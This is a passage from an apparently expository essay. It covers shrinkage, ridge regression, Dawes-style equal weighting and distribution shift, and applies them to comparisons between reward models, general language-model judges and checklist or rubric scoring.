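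Efron and Morris tested the rule on 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, predicting their batting averages for the rest of it. They first transformed the averages so that each had a variance of about 1. They then shrank each average toward the mean of all 18 players. Because that mean also came from the data, they replaced k − 2 in the formula with k − 3. The estimated weights were 79% on the group mean and 21% on the player's own record.

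Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5, and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson started the season hitting .178, shrinkage raised his prediction to .244, and he hit .316 for the rest of the season.

Shrinkage made the prediction for Roberto Clemente slightly worse. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as an unusually good hitter. His early average was .400, the rule pulled it down to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The theorem covers only the total error. With k means, the expected error for a single one can be as much as about k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage, or 4.5 times for 18 means.

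Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far the rule could move any one estimate. With a mild limit, Clemente's prediction was .334 and the total error was 3.9 times lower than without shrinkage. With a stricter limit, his prediction was .351, but the total error was only 3.0 times lower.

The exact James–Stein guarantee also depends on how error is measured. Efron writes that attempts to extend it to other distributions, or to measures other than total squared error, produced encouraging results for large samples but nothing as strong. A judge choosing between two answers is scored as right or wrong rather than by squared error, so the guarantee does not cover its accuracy.

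### Ridge regression toward a target

Ridge regression shrinks the weights while fitting them. In the general version used by Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, the fitted weights w_j minimize

Σ (outcome − prediction)² + λ Σ (w_j − t_j)².

The first sum runs over the cases and the second over the predictors. λ sets the penalty for moving the weights away from their targets t_j. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the weights approach their targets. Textbook ridge regression sets every t_j to zero.

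For standardized, uncorrelated predictors, the result is a weighted average that puts a share of n/(n + λ) on the ordinary regression weights and the rest on the target. The best λ is s²p/B. In the example, this is 75 at every sample size, so the target counts as much as 75 cases of data. Fixed and fitted weights also tie at 75 cases. When predictors are correlated, ridge regression most strongly shrinks the combinations of weights that the data determines least precisely.

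Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared targets on 20 datasets that psychologists had used to test simple decision rules. Each task was to say which of two options ranked higher on some outcome, after training on 50 such comparisons. Accuracy held up at every value of λ when the target was equal weights, but fell at high λ when the target was zero. An arbitrary target, made by shuffling regression weights among the predictors, was not robust either, so a target has to be sensible as well as nonzero.

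Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. The target and the penalty together act as a prior, which is the forecaster's belief about the weights before seeing the data. A higher λ means a stronger belief that the true weights are close to the target.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that weighting becomes equal as such a prior becomes infinitely strong. The result is tallying, which counts how many predictors favor each option and picks the option with more. Their prior for each weight is a bell curve centered on zero, with the half that has the wrong sign cut off. As the curve narrows, the data matters less and each estimated weight approaches the mean of its prior, which is √(2/π), or about .8, times the standard deviation of the uncut bell curve. The weights all shrink toward zero, but the ratios between their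 sizes approach 1, and only their relative sizes affect the choice between two options.

Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior on the same 20 datasets. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every dataset and at every training size, beating both tallying and regression.

Regression also beat tallying in these tests, because the researchers had given every model the correct signs. Simple rules beat regression again only when the models had to estimate the signs from the training data. Some of the reputation of equal weights may therefore come from comparisons in which regression estimated signs wrongly.

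They conclude that simple rules work because the rules' built-in assumptions roughly fit the world, not because the rules ignore data. They write that "it is never optimal to discard information."

That conclusion is about the best possible prior, which a forecaster has to find. Parpart and colleagues plotted test accuracy for every strength of prior, so the peaks show what a forecaster could achieve by knowing the right strength in advance. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, instead chose the strength by cross-validation. Their method penalizes squared differences between every pair of weights, which pulls the weights toward each other.

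Averaged over 13 real datasets, pure equal weights did best on very small training sets, and the mixture did best on small to medium ones. On large training sets, all the methods with tuned shrinkage did equally well. On a diabetes-progression dataset, equal weights led with up to 25 training cases and fell behind with more than 40. With very little training data, tuning the amount of shrinkage can lose more accuracy than the shrinkage gains.

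Those results are probably somewhat biased toward equal weights, because Lichtenberg and Şimşek used the whole dataset, including the test cases, to pick the relevant predictors and their signs. They did this to imitate an expert's knowledge. When they estimated signs from the training data alone, their mixture performed about as well on average as a standard shrinkage method.

### The case for "less is more"

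Gigerenzer and Brighton use the same statistics to go further, arguing that beyond some point more information or computation makes predictions worse, even when obtaining the information and doing the computation take no effort. They don't claim that less information is always better.

They defend "specialized" rules against "general-purpose" ones, but by "general-purpose" they mean a flexible model with many adjustable parameters, which has high variance when data is scarce. A general judge has no parameters fitted to the preference data in question, so their argument does not support specialized judges over general ones.

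Their evidence starts with a fairer version of Dawes's comparison, because Dawes and his colleagues had cross-validated regression but not equal weights. Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein later cross-validated both on 20 prediction problems, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the training data better, but on average tallying, which weights all cues equally, was more accurate on new cases.

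"Take-the-best," an even simpler rule, was more accurate than both tallying and regression. It checks the predictors one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides as soon as one favors an option. It used 2.4 predictors on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two. On the task of judging which of two cities had more people, it also beat decision trees and a nearest-neighbor method at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute this to low variance. Take-the-best ignores the correlations between predictors, which its competitors have to estimate from a few cases.

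They report that tallying tends to beat regression when the predictors explain at most half the variance, when there are ten or fewer cases per predictor, and when the predictors are correlated. The first two conditions fit the comparison of B with V, because more noise and fewer cases both raise V.

But ignoring information does not always reduce variance. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a version that accounted for dependence between predictors, almost entirely because its variance was higher.

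The two sides disagree less about the statistics than their slogans suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton count ridge regression as support for their view because it adds some bias to reduce variance, while Parpart and colleagues count it as support for theirs because it still uses all the data. They still disagree about whether forecasters can usually find a good enough prior to beat a simple rule.

The best evidence that methods fitted to data sometimes fail to beat a simple rule comes from investing. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a comparison of 14 optimizing methods with dividing money equally among the available assets. The optimizing methods used ten years of past returns to choose investments for the next month, while the equal split used no data. Across seven investment problems, the equal split ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another,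 and none of the optimizing methods consistently earned more.

Some of the 14 methods were Bayesian, so they already combined data with a prior, and they still had no consistent advantage. A better prior might have beaten the equal split, but ten years of data did not reveal one. Markets also change over time, so distribution shift may explain part of this result.

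## How distribution shift reverses a ranking

The comparison of V with B assumed that training cases and new cases come from the same source. When they don't, fitted weights can go from clearly better than fixed weights to clearly worse, even though neither set has changed. More training data can undo the reversal if only the mix of cases has changed, but not if people now want something different from an answer.

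### Thin coverage in training

Under covariate shift, the predictors have a different distribution in use than in training, but their relationship with the outcome stays the same. For example, a training dataset of casual chat might contain hardly any code, so the weights on code-related features would be poorly determined, which matters little until users start asking for code.

Let S be the covariance matrix of the predictors in training (the table of their variances and covariances), and let T be the same matrix for the cases in use. The errors in the fitted weights have a covariance of about s²S⁻¹/n, so they are largest for predictors that hardly varied in training. Each error then does damage in proportion to how much its predictor varies in use. The average cost on the new cases is

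V = s² trace(T S⁻¹) / n.

For uncorrelated predictors, trace(T S⁻¹) is the sum of the ratios of each predictor's variance in use to its variance in training. Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier s²p/n. The error from fixed weights, B, depends on T but not on S. If the predictors are uncorrelated and their fixed weights are wrong by d₁, d₂ and so on, B is the sum of each d² times that predictor's variance in use.

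This example uses two uncorrelated predictors and a noise variance of .6. The first predictor has a variance of 1 in training and in use. The second has a variance of .01 in training and 1 in use. Each fixed weight is off by .2. With 500 training cases, estimation error in the fitted weights adds .6 × (1 + 1)/500 to the mean squared prediction error before the shift and .6 × (1 + 100)/500 after it.

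| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, 500 cases | .0024 | .1212 |
| Fixed weights | .0404 | .0800 |
| Fitted weights, 5,000 cases | .0002 | .0121 |

Almost all the damage comes from the second predictor. Its fitted weight typically misses the true one by about .35, compared with .2 for the fixed weight. This miss adds only .0012 to the error in training, where the predictor barely varies, but .12 after the shift. With these variances, a crossover occurs for any training set with between 30 and 757 cases.

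Some shifts can't reverse the ranking. If T is just S multiplied by a constant, both losses change by the same factor and the better set of weights stays better. The ranking can reverse only if the shift makes some directions of variation more important relative to others.

The averages of the predictors can also move. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give the large-sample cost of ordinary regression in that case as

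(s²/n) × [1 + trace(T S⁻¹) + mᵀS⁻¹m],

where m is the change in the averages and the 1 comes from estimating an intercept. For uncorrelated predictors, the last term adds up the squared changes, measured in training standard deviations. With ten predictors whose variances stay the same, the bracket is 11 before the shift. If one average moves by three standard deviations, the bracket rises to 20 and the cost nearly doubles.

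Hou and Zheng also show that a forecaster who knows the average and spread of outcomes in deployment can reduce the error by rescaling the predictions to match them. Rescaling doesn't help a judge that only has to rank answers, and neither does shrinking every weight by the same proportion.

### When more data is enough

With 5,000 training cases instead of 500, the fitted weights in the example win again after the shift, .0121 to .08, because more data still reduces V but not B.

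*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general version. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Ordinary regression does this when the noise is normally distributed, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss does it for preferences. If the model can represent the true relationship and the sample is large enough, no other method that uses only the training data can improve on maximum likelihood's worst-case error under covariate shift by more than a constant factor. The result covers logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression when its features are fixed.

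This is consistent with the crossover at 500 cases. The guarantee covers the worst case over a range of possible true weights, so fixed weights that happen to be close to the true ones can still do better.

Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption of a correct model is increasingly realistic because large models can represent almost any relationship. But their theorem also requires the training data to carry some information about every parameter. If a predictor never varies in training, its ratio in the trace is infinite, and more data from the same source doesn't help. A neural network with more parameters than training examples may well have many combinations of parameters that the training data doesn't constrain. Fine-tuning also changes the features, which the linear formulas treat as fixed.

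### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if no choice of weights reproduces the true relationship. Suppose an answer x hundred words long has quality 2x − x², which rises up to 100 words and falls after that. If the training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, the best-fitting straight line is x + 1/6, with a mean squared error of only .006.

Now suppose the answers in use run from 100 to 200 words. The line keeps rising while quality falls, so it ranks every pair of answers backwards, and its mean squared error is 1.34. A flat prediction of 2/3, which ignores length, has an error of .089 in both ranges. This is another crossover, and collecting more short answers would not remove it.

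A few long answers in training may not be enough either. If they make up 5% of the training set, the best line still has an upward slope of .57 and misranks every pair of long answers.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied weighting each training case by how common such cases are in use relative to training. In the example, short answers would get a weight of zero and the slope would become −1, which ranks every pair of long answers correctly. But the fit would use only one training case in twenty, so the line would have a much higher variance.

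Shimodaira proved that this weighting is the best choice for a misspecified model as the sample grows, while no weighting is best for a correct model. For moderate samples, the best choice is somewhere in between. Weighting also requires training data that covers the cases in use, so it cannot correct for long answers if the training set has none.

The developer could instead add x² as a second predictor. The model would then be correct, and the remaining problem would be thin coverage, which more data can fix.

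### When the standard changes

A change in how a feature relates to quality is harder to fix. Suppose the raters who labeled the training data give length a weight of .5, while the product's new users give it a weight of -.5. Suppose also that length has a variance of 1 and that there is enough data to estimate the raters' weight almost exactly.

| Weight on length | Cost with the old raters | Cost with the new users |
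|---|---|---|
| Fitted (.5) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Neutral (0) | .25 | .25 |

More labels from the old raters would only confirm the wrong weight. Reweighting doesn't help either, because the raters reward length in every kind of case. In a mix of old and new users, the neutral weight is better once new users account for more than a quarter of cases.

The neutral weight does better, however, only after a large change, when the true weight falls below .25, half its old value. If the new users still liked length but gave it a weight of .3, the loss would be .04 with the fitted weight and .09 with the neutral one.

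The neutral weight wins in the table only because it is closer to what the new users want. A fixed weight of .5 would lose by as much as the fitted one. Similarly, a general judge benefits from a changed standard only if its standard is closer to the new one than the specialized judge's is. If the general judge also rewards length, it can fail along with the specialized judge.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a change in the standard depends partly on what the judge can read. A switch between groups of users changes only the inputs if the prompts make clear what each group wants, but it changes the standard if they don't.

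### Hand's case for simple classifiers

Banks have long dealt with both problems when predicting which borrowers will default. The applicants change with the economy and with marketing, and the definition of default can change too, for instance from three months in arrears to four. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) uses this experience to argue that much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated classifiers disappears in practice. Simple methods already capture the large differences between classes, so sophisticated ones gain their extra accuracy from finer details, which Hand considers less likely to hold after a shift.

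Hand tested this on unsecured personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He compared a simple method, linear discriminant analysis, which separates good and bad borrowers with a weighted sum of predictors, with a more complex one, a decision tree, which splits borrowers into groups through a series of questions. He trained both on every second customer among the first 5,000 and tested them on the alternate customers up to the 60,000th.

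The tree had a lower cost of errors at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would not have had complete outcomes for the first 5,000 customers until about then. By the time the bank could have started using the tree, much of its advantage was disappearing.

This is evidence that a shift can shrink a lead, but not that it can reverse one. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner who supports Hand in *Comment*, suggests only that the tree might eventually become worse. The comparison also covers only one dataset and two methods. Hand fitted both methods to the same borrowers, so neither corresponds to a general judge.

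*Comment* (Friedman, 2006) disputes the idea that simple methods resist drift better. Most modern methods have a setting like λ in ridge regression, so a forecaster who expects drift can regularize them as much as necessary. Friedman saw no general reason why a heavily regularized modern method should perform worse under drift than an older one. He also warned that cross-validation will lead to too little regularization, because it tests a model on data from the old distribution.

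The two-predictor example supports Friedman's point. Ridge regression that shrinks toward the fixed weights with a penalty of λ = 15 would reduce the loss after the shift from .1212 to .0312, well below the fixed weights' .08. Before the shift, the same penalty would reduce the loss only from .0024 to .0015. Cross-validation on 500 cases could not reliably detect a gain that small, so a forecaster relying on it would have little reason to choose that penalty.

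Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted that heavier shrinkage can deal with drift, but pointed out that a forecaster who can't tell how much shrinkage is needed has no reason to expect the modern method, even with shrinkage, to beat the simple one. He also suggested that drift may matter more in credit scoring and fraud detection than in the scientific and engineering applications Friedman had in mind. Judging answers for people is probably closer to credit scoring, since it depends on what people ask for and what they like.

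Friedman and Hand also read the same accuracy figures in opposite ways. On ten datasets, linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the improvement that the best known method made over always guessing the most common class. But Friedman noted that it made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the datasets, and nearly six times as many on one. Both descriptions are correct, but Friedman's matters more when every error is serious and the distribution of cases is stable, while the first matters more when a small shift could outweigh the difference between the methods.

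Stine (2006), in *Comment*, asked for more real examples of complex models failing and described one. Stine had helped a company build a classifier to identify promising job applicants. It took two years to learn which employees succeeded. By then the economy had changed, different people were applying, and the company had redesigned its application form around the questions the classifier relied on. The classifier disappointed, but Stine doubted that another model would have done better. The drift probably would have made any model less accurate without changing how the models ranked.

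*Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) gives the clearest reversal in the exchange. It compares a full decision tree with a tree that asks only one question, using Japanese credit data. Which tree was cheaper depended on how common each class was and how costly each type of mistake was. Holte combined these into a single number between 0 and 1. The full tree was cheaper below about .45, and the one-question tree above it. A bank could therefore see the ranking reverse without any change in what good and bad borrowers look like. Holte's method shows in advance where the ranking reverses, but it can't handle shifts within a class.

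### Accuracy on the line

The strongest empirical objection to expecting frequent reversals comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on images like their training images and on images from a different source. Nearly all the models were less accurate on the second set. But on many pairs of datasets, the models that were better in-distribution were also better out-of-distribution, with few exceptions.

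The researchers plotted each model's two accuracies against each other after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table gives the R² of a straight line fitted to the points, where 1 means a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labeled photographs.

| Change between training and testing | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new test set built the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | .997 |
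| ImageNet to a new test set built the same way | .996 |
| Satellite images to images from later years | .984 |
| Wildlife photos to photos from new cameras, pretrained models | .881 |
| Wildlife photos to photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | .536 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with added noise that has the images' covariance | .93 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with added noise that has a different covariance | .44 |

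Old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbors were on the same line as neural networks. Training on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data moved the models only along the line. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fitting the training data more closely generally makes a model worse on other data.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Two classes have normally distributed features, with the same variance in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the class averages in a random direction. If there are many features, that random direction hardly matters to any given linear classifier, and the transformed accuracies satisfy

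Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = .7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 82% and one with 75% falls to 68%. Both lose accuracy, but their order stays the same.

### When the line breaks

The theory predicts that the pattern will break down when the shift changes more than the overall scale of the covariance. The formulas for V and B give the same condition for a reversal. The last two rows of the table support this prediction. Adding noise with the same covariance as the images left most of the pattern intact, while adding independent noise of equal variance to every pixel largely destroyed it.

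Results on a medical dataset deviated further from the line. The models had to detect tumors in tissue samples from a hospital that had not contributed to the training data, where staff stained and photographed the samples differently. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so in-distribution accuracy was almost useless for choosing between these models.

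The most important exception for a comparison with general judges is a model with no training on the task. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 without further training, limiting their answers to the relevant classes. These models formed a separate line from models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. When pretrained models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, they fell on the same line as the models trained on CIFAR-10.

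A general judge resembles the untrained case and a specialized judge the fine-tuned one, so a line through specialized judges alone can't rule out a crossover between the two types, though having a separate line for each type doesn't guarantee one. If specialized judges follow the line with a slope of .7 and general judges lose no accuracy under the shift, a specialized judge with 90% accuracy falls to 82%. A general judge at 75% would still be less accurate, and only one that started between 82% and 90% would overtake it. A reversal therefore requires either that the two judges have similar accuracy before the shift or that the shift is severe.

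In the image tests, the correct label also stays the same when the distribution shifts. A photograph of a deer shows a deer whichever camera took it, but two groups of users can disagree about which answer is better. In the length example, each increase in the weight from 0 toward .5 makes the model better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution.

The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also turn negative when the standard for a correct answer stays the same. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that label noise combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct answer, can cause this. They prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Because human preference labels are noisy, this exception is more worrying for reward models than for models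 trained on carefully labeled photographs. Shortcuts can also make the relationship negative when a model learns them instead of more complex features that matter.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can be negatively related in practice as well as in theory. On the datasets where this happened, the models that did best out-of-distribution had somewhat lower in-distribution accuracy. Researchers commonly keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores, so on such datasets they would discard the best out-of-distribution models before testing them on unfamiliar data.

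## How far Dawes's result applies to language-model judges

Dawes studied grades, diagnoses and bullets, so his results support general judges only by analogy. The argument has five steps:

1. Fitted weights predict worse than fixed ones when there is too little data for the number of weights.
2. A reward model fits its criteria to a limited set of preferences.
3. A general judge brings criteria that nobody fitted to that set.
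4. Those criteria have roughly the right signs, meaning that the qualities the judge rewards usually do make answers better.
5. A general judge should therefore hold up better under distribution shift.

The first step follows from comparing B with V, but the argument as a whole is too broad. In two of Dawes's three comparisons, equal weights beat regression on new cases from the same source. If reward models were short of data in the same way, general judges would beat them in-distribution too, and there would be no crossover. The argument explains a crossover only if the preference set has plenty of data on familiar cases and too little on unfamiliar ones.

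### How much a reward model depends on its sample

Reward models can be useful with far less data per parameter than Dawes recommended per predictor. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) trained scalar reward models on 10,000 comparisons each, starting from a language model with 3 billion parameters. That is 300,000 parameters per comparison, whereas Dawes recommended at least 15 cases per predictor. When reward models of this kind picked the best of 16 answers, their choice beat a random one 59% of the time on one dataset and 56% on another, as judged by Claude 2.

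Pretraining is probably the reason, because fine-tuning briefly adjusts weights that already capture a great deal about language. This makes it resemble ridge regression toward an informative target.

The choice of sample still mattered. Go and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, used the first to choose the best of up to 256 answers, and scored those choices with the second. The two models' scores diverged more as the number of answers to choose from increased.

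They also tested a model with only 14 coefficients to fit. A prompted language model scored each answer on 13 features, such as factuality, relevance and readability, and logistic regression combined these scores with the answer's length. With more than 700 comparisons per coefficient, two models trained on separate samples agreed much more closely. When the same base model scored the features, the chosen answers beat random ones 74% of the time on the first dataset. On the second, the lead over the ordinary reward model was only 58% to 56%, well within the margin of error.

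A reward model therefore does depend on which preferences it is trained on, and fitting fewer numbers reduces that dependence. This doesn't show that equal weights would do better, because Go and colleagues fitted their weights. Nor does it show that a model should use as few features as possible. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features automatically. Its features performed about as well as the same number of hand-picked ones, and better when it used more.

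### Where a general judge's criteria come from

A general judge has no parameters fitted to the local preferences, so chance patterns in that sample can't affect it. In this respect it is like a model with equal weights. Unlike that simple model, however, the judge is very large and has been fitted to other data, often including other people's preferences, so it may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

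Dawes's condition is that a higher value of a predictor should always count in the same direction. He could safely assume that a higher exam score was good, but the direction is less certain for the features of an answer that a language model judges. More detail improves some answers and spoils others. In the earlier example of two ocean animals, the untrained Llama model rewarded an extra animal that the user had not asked for. The right direction can also depend on the rest of the answer, which breaks Dawes's condition. Detail, for example, makes a correct explanation more useful and a false one more convincing.

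Reward models also depart from the condition because nobody can set the signs of their features in advance. People chose Dawes's predictors and knew what each one measured, but a reward model's features come from training, and fine-tuning changes them.

### The general judge as clinician

A bigger problem for the analogy is that Dawes's work can be read as support for specialized judges. His clinicians looked at all the information and gave an overall verdict, as a general judge does when it reads two answers and names the better one. A reward model is more like the formula that beat them, because it applies weights fitted to past cases. Regression beat the average human judge in every study for which Dawes had a cross-validated figure.

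| In Dawes's studies | Closest counterpart among judges of answers |
|---|---|
| A clinician's overall verdict | A general judge asked which answer is better |
| Regression fitted to outcomes | A reward model fitted to preferences |
| A model of the judge | A reward model fitted to a general judge's verdicts |
| Equal weights on chosen predictors | A checklist scored item by item and added up |

*ClinicalBench* (2024) put language models in the clinician's role, comparing 14 general-purpose and 8 medical language models with 11 traditional machine-learning models on three clinical prediction tasks. The language models did not beat the traditional ones, even with various prompts and fine-tuning. Today's language models are much stronger, so the result may no longer hold.

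Dawes's clinicians were also independent of the local sample, since nobody had fitted their judgment to the patients in the study. They still predicted less accurately than equal weights, so independence is not enough to give a judge the advantage. Equal weights also always give the same verdict on the same case, whereas a holistic judge's verdicts can vary. If U is the variance of those repeated verdicts, the holistic judge's avoidable error is B + U, compared with B for equal weights. The general judge therefore has the advantage over fitted weights only if B + U is less than V.

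A judge's independence from the local sample is therefore still a reason to expect some protection from distribution shift, but Dawes's work gives no reason to prefer a holistic verdict to a formula.

The table also doesn't make clear what a reward model predicts. Dawes's outcomes, such as grades, were separate from the judges' opinions, whereas a reward model is fitted to opinions. If the goal is to predict what people prefer, the reward model resembles a regression fitted to outcomes. But if the goal is to identify sound medical advice, which the labellers can't always recognize, it is only a model of the labellers' judgment. In Dawes's studies, models of judges usually beat the judges they imitated but lost to models that weighted the predictors equally.

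### Checklists as improper models

Dawes and Corrigan summed up their advice as "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." With a checklist, a general model chooses the variables by writing criteria for a prompt, then scores an answer on each one, and a fixed formula adds up the scores. This is an improper model as long as nobody fits the weights to preferences, even if the weights are unequal.

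Scoring each item separately may also reduce halo effects, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of individual qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as the reason its main tests have language models judge one criterion at a time.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to train a language model in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They started with 130,000 user instructions and had small models write answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes/no questions and rated each question's importance from 0 to 100. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring an answer to be direct and suitable in tone. Without it, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the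 answer itself.

The large model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the 25 scores for each item. For requirements that code could check exactly, such as including a certain word, they also ran a program and averaged its result with the model's score. They then used a weighted average over the items to decide which of two answers was better, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these comparisons.

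For comparison, they trained the same model on the verdicts of two leading reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). They also used the 72-billion-parameter model as a general judge. It received a nearly identical prompt but no checklist, and they averaged 25 of its scores. The first three benchmarks below measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two measure win rates on general requests, adjusted for style or length.

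| Source of verdicts | IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| General judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

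Only the checklist method improved on the starting model in every column, though barely on IFEval. Skywork did better on general requests, so the paper's title is too strong. The comparison with the reward models also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of model size, because the model scoring the checklists was far larger than either reward model.

The comparison with the general judge is cleaner, since the same large model did the scoring. The checklist led by between 3.7 and 8 points. Programs don't explain all of that lead, because the checklist still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain it all either, since both methods averaged 25 scores.

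One example suggests that the checklist helps by directing the judge's attention to each requirement. A user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish. The general judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

The wording of the checklist also mattered. The FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8 when the large model wrote the items from the instruction without seeing any answers.

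The checklist was much weaker as a judge of fixed pairs. On RewardBench's safety category it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues did not design the method for safety. When the requirements are drawn from a harmful request, an answer scores higher for carrying it out, so the signs are probably wrong whenever a refusal is better. The checklist also trailed both reward models on reasoning, with 88.5% against 98.1% and 97.3%. On the difficult chat questions it beat ArmoRM, by 80.7% to 76.8%, but not Skywork.

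### Adding up or judging the whole

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether, given a fixed set of criteria, adding up judgments on each one works better than asking for an overall rating. For each medical or scientific question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, usually with access to a reference answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini checked the response against each criterion, and the score was a weighted sum of the results. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. In the other version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

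Training with the single rating produced better models overall, the opposite of what Dawes's work would suggest. But the weighted sum used yes/no checks, so only the single rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, could give credit for partly meeting a criterion. The test therefore changed both how the criteria were combined and how precise the scores were.

The rubric itself helped more clearly. On 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a model trained on ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. Models trained with rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers and 35.9% when they were written with them. HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics, which may favor models trained on rubrics, but training on rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions.

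Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four equally weighted criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness. This did worse than using rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed criteria missing each question's particular requirements, and equal weights can't make up for a missing predictor.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it itemizes the candidate answer or the reference. The judges had to decide whether the candidate fully matched the reference. On ASQA, a set of questions that each have several correct answers, some candidates gave only half of the answers in the reference. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of these as incomplete when it listed and checked the candidate's claims, because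 nothing on the list was wrong. It recognized 87% when it listed the reference's claims and looked for each one in the candidate.

The accuracy of an overall judgment fell between the two. On TruthfulQA, where bad answers contain misconceptions rather than omissions, checking the candidate's claims was at least as accurate as an overall judgment. Zhang's judges reached the final verdict themselves, so the experiment tests the choice of items, not the benefit of adding them up.

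### Equal and unequal rubric weights

If Dawes's flat optimum carries over to rubrics, changing the weights should matter little. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, compared equal weights with eight other schemes on six benchmarks, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Equal weights picked the preferred answer 73.0% of the time on average. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign all the weights at once raised this only to 73.2%. Their own method reached 75.7% by asking which criterion in each pair matters more and deriving weights from the replies.

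None of these schemes fitted its weights to preferences, so the comparison was between improper models. However, Yang and colleagues chose two settings of their method separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly improved its results.

They also give two examples of how equal weights go wrong. In the first, which asks for the capital of France, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats one that correctly names Paris, because it meets more criteria. In the second, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times. To avoid the first problem, *RightDiff* doesn't use a simple vote. In its training examples, a language model settles conflicts between criteria by how serious each violation is.

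Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with equal weights as the reward raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.1% to 33.8%, while training with the pairwise weights raised it to 37.7%. Equal weights therefore produced about half the improvement that the pairwise weights did, even though they were only a few points less accurate at choosing between answers.

Accuracy seems even less sensitive to how scores are combined in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared four ways of combining the scores, including grouping related criteria and correcting for overlap. Accuracy changed by less than two points. However, their baseline already used importance scores, so the comparison did not test equal weights.

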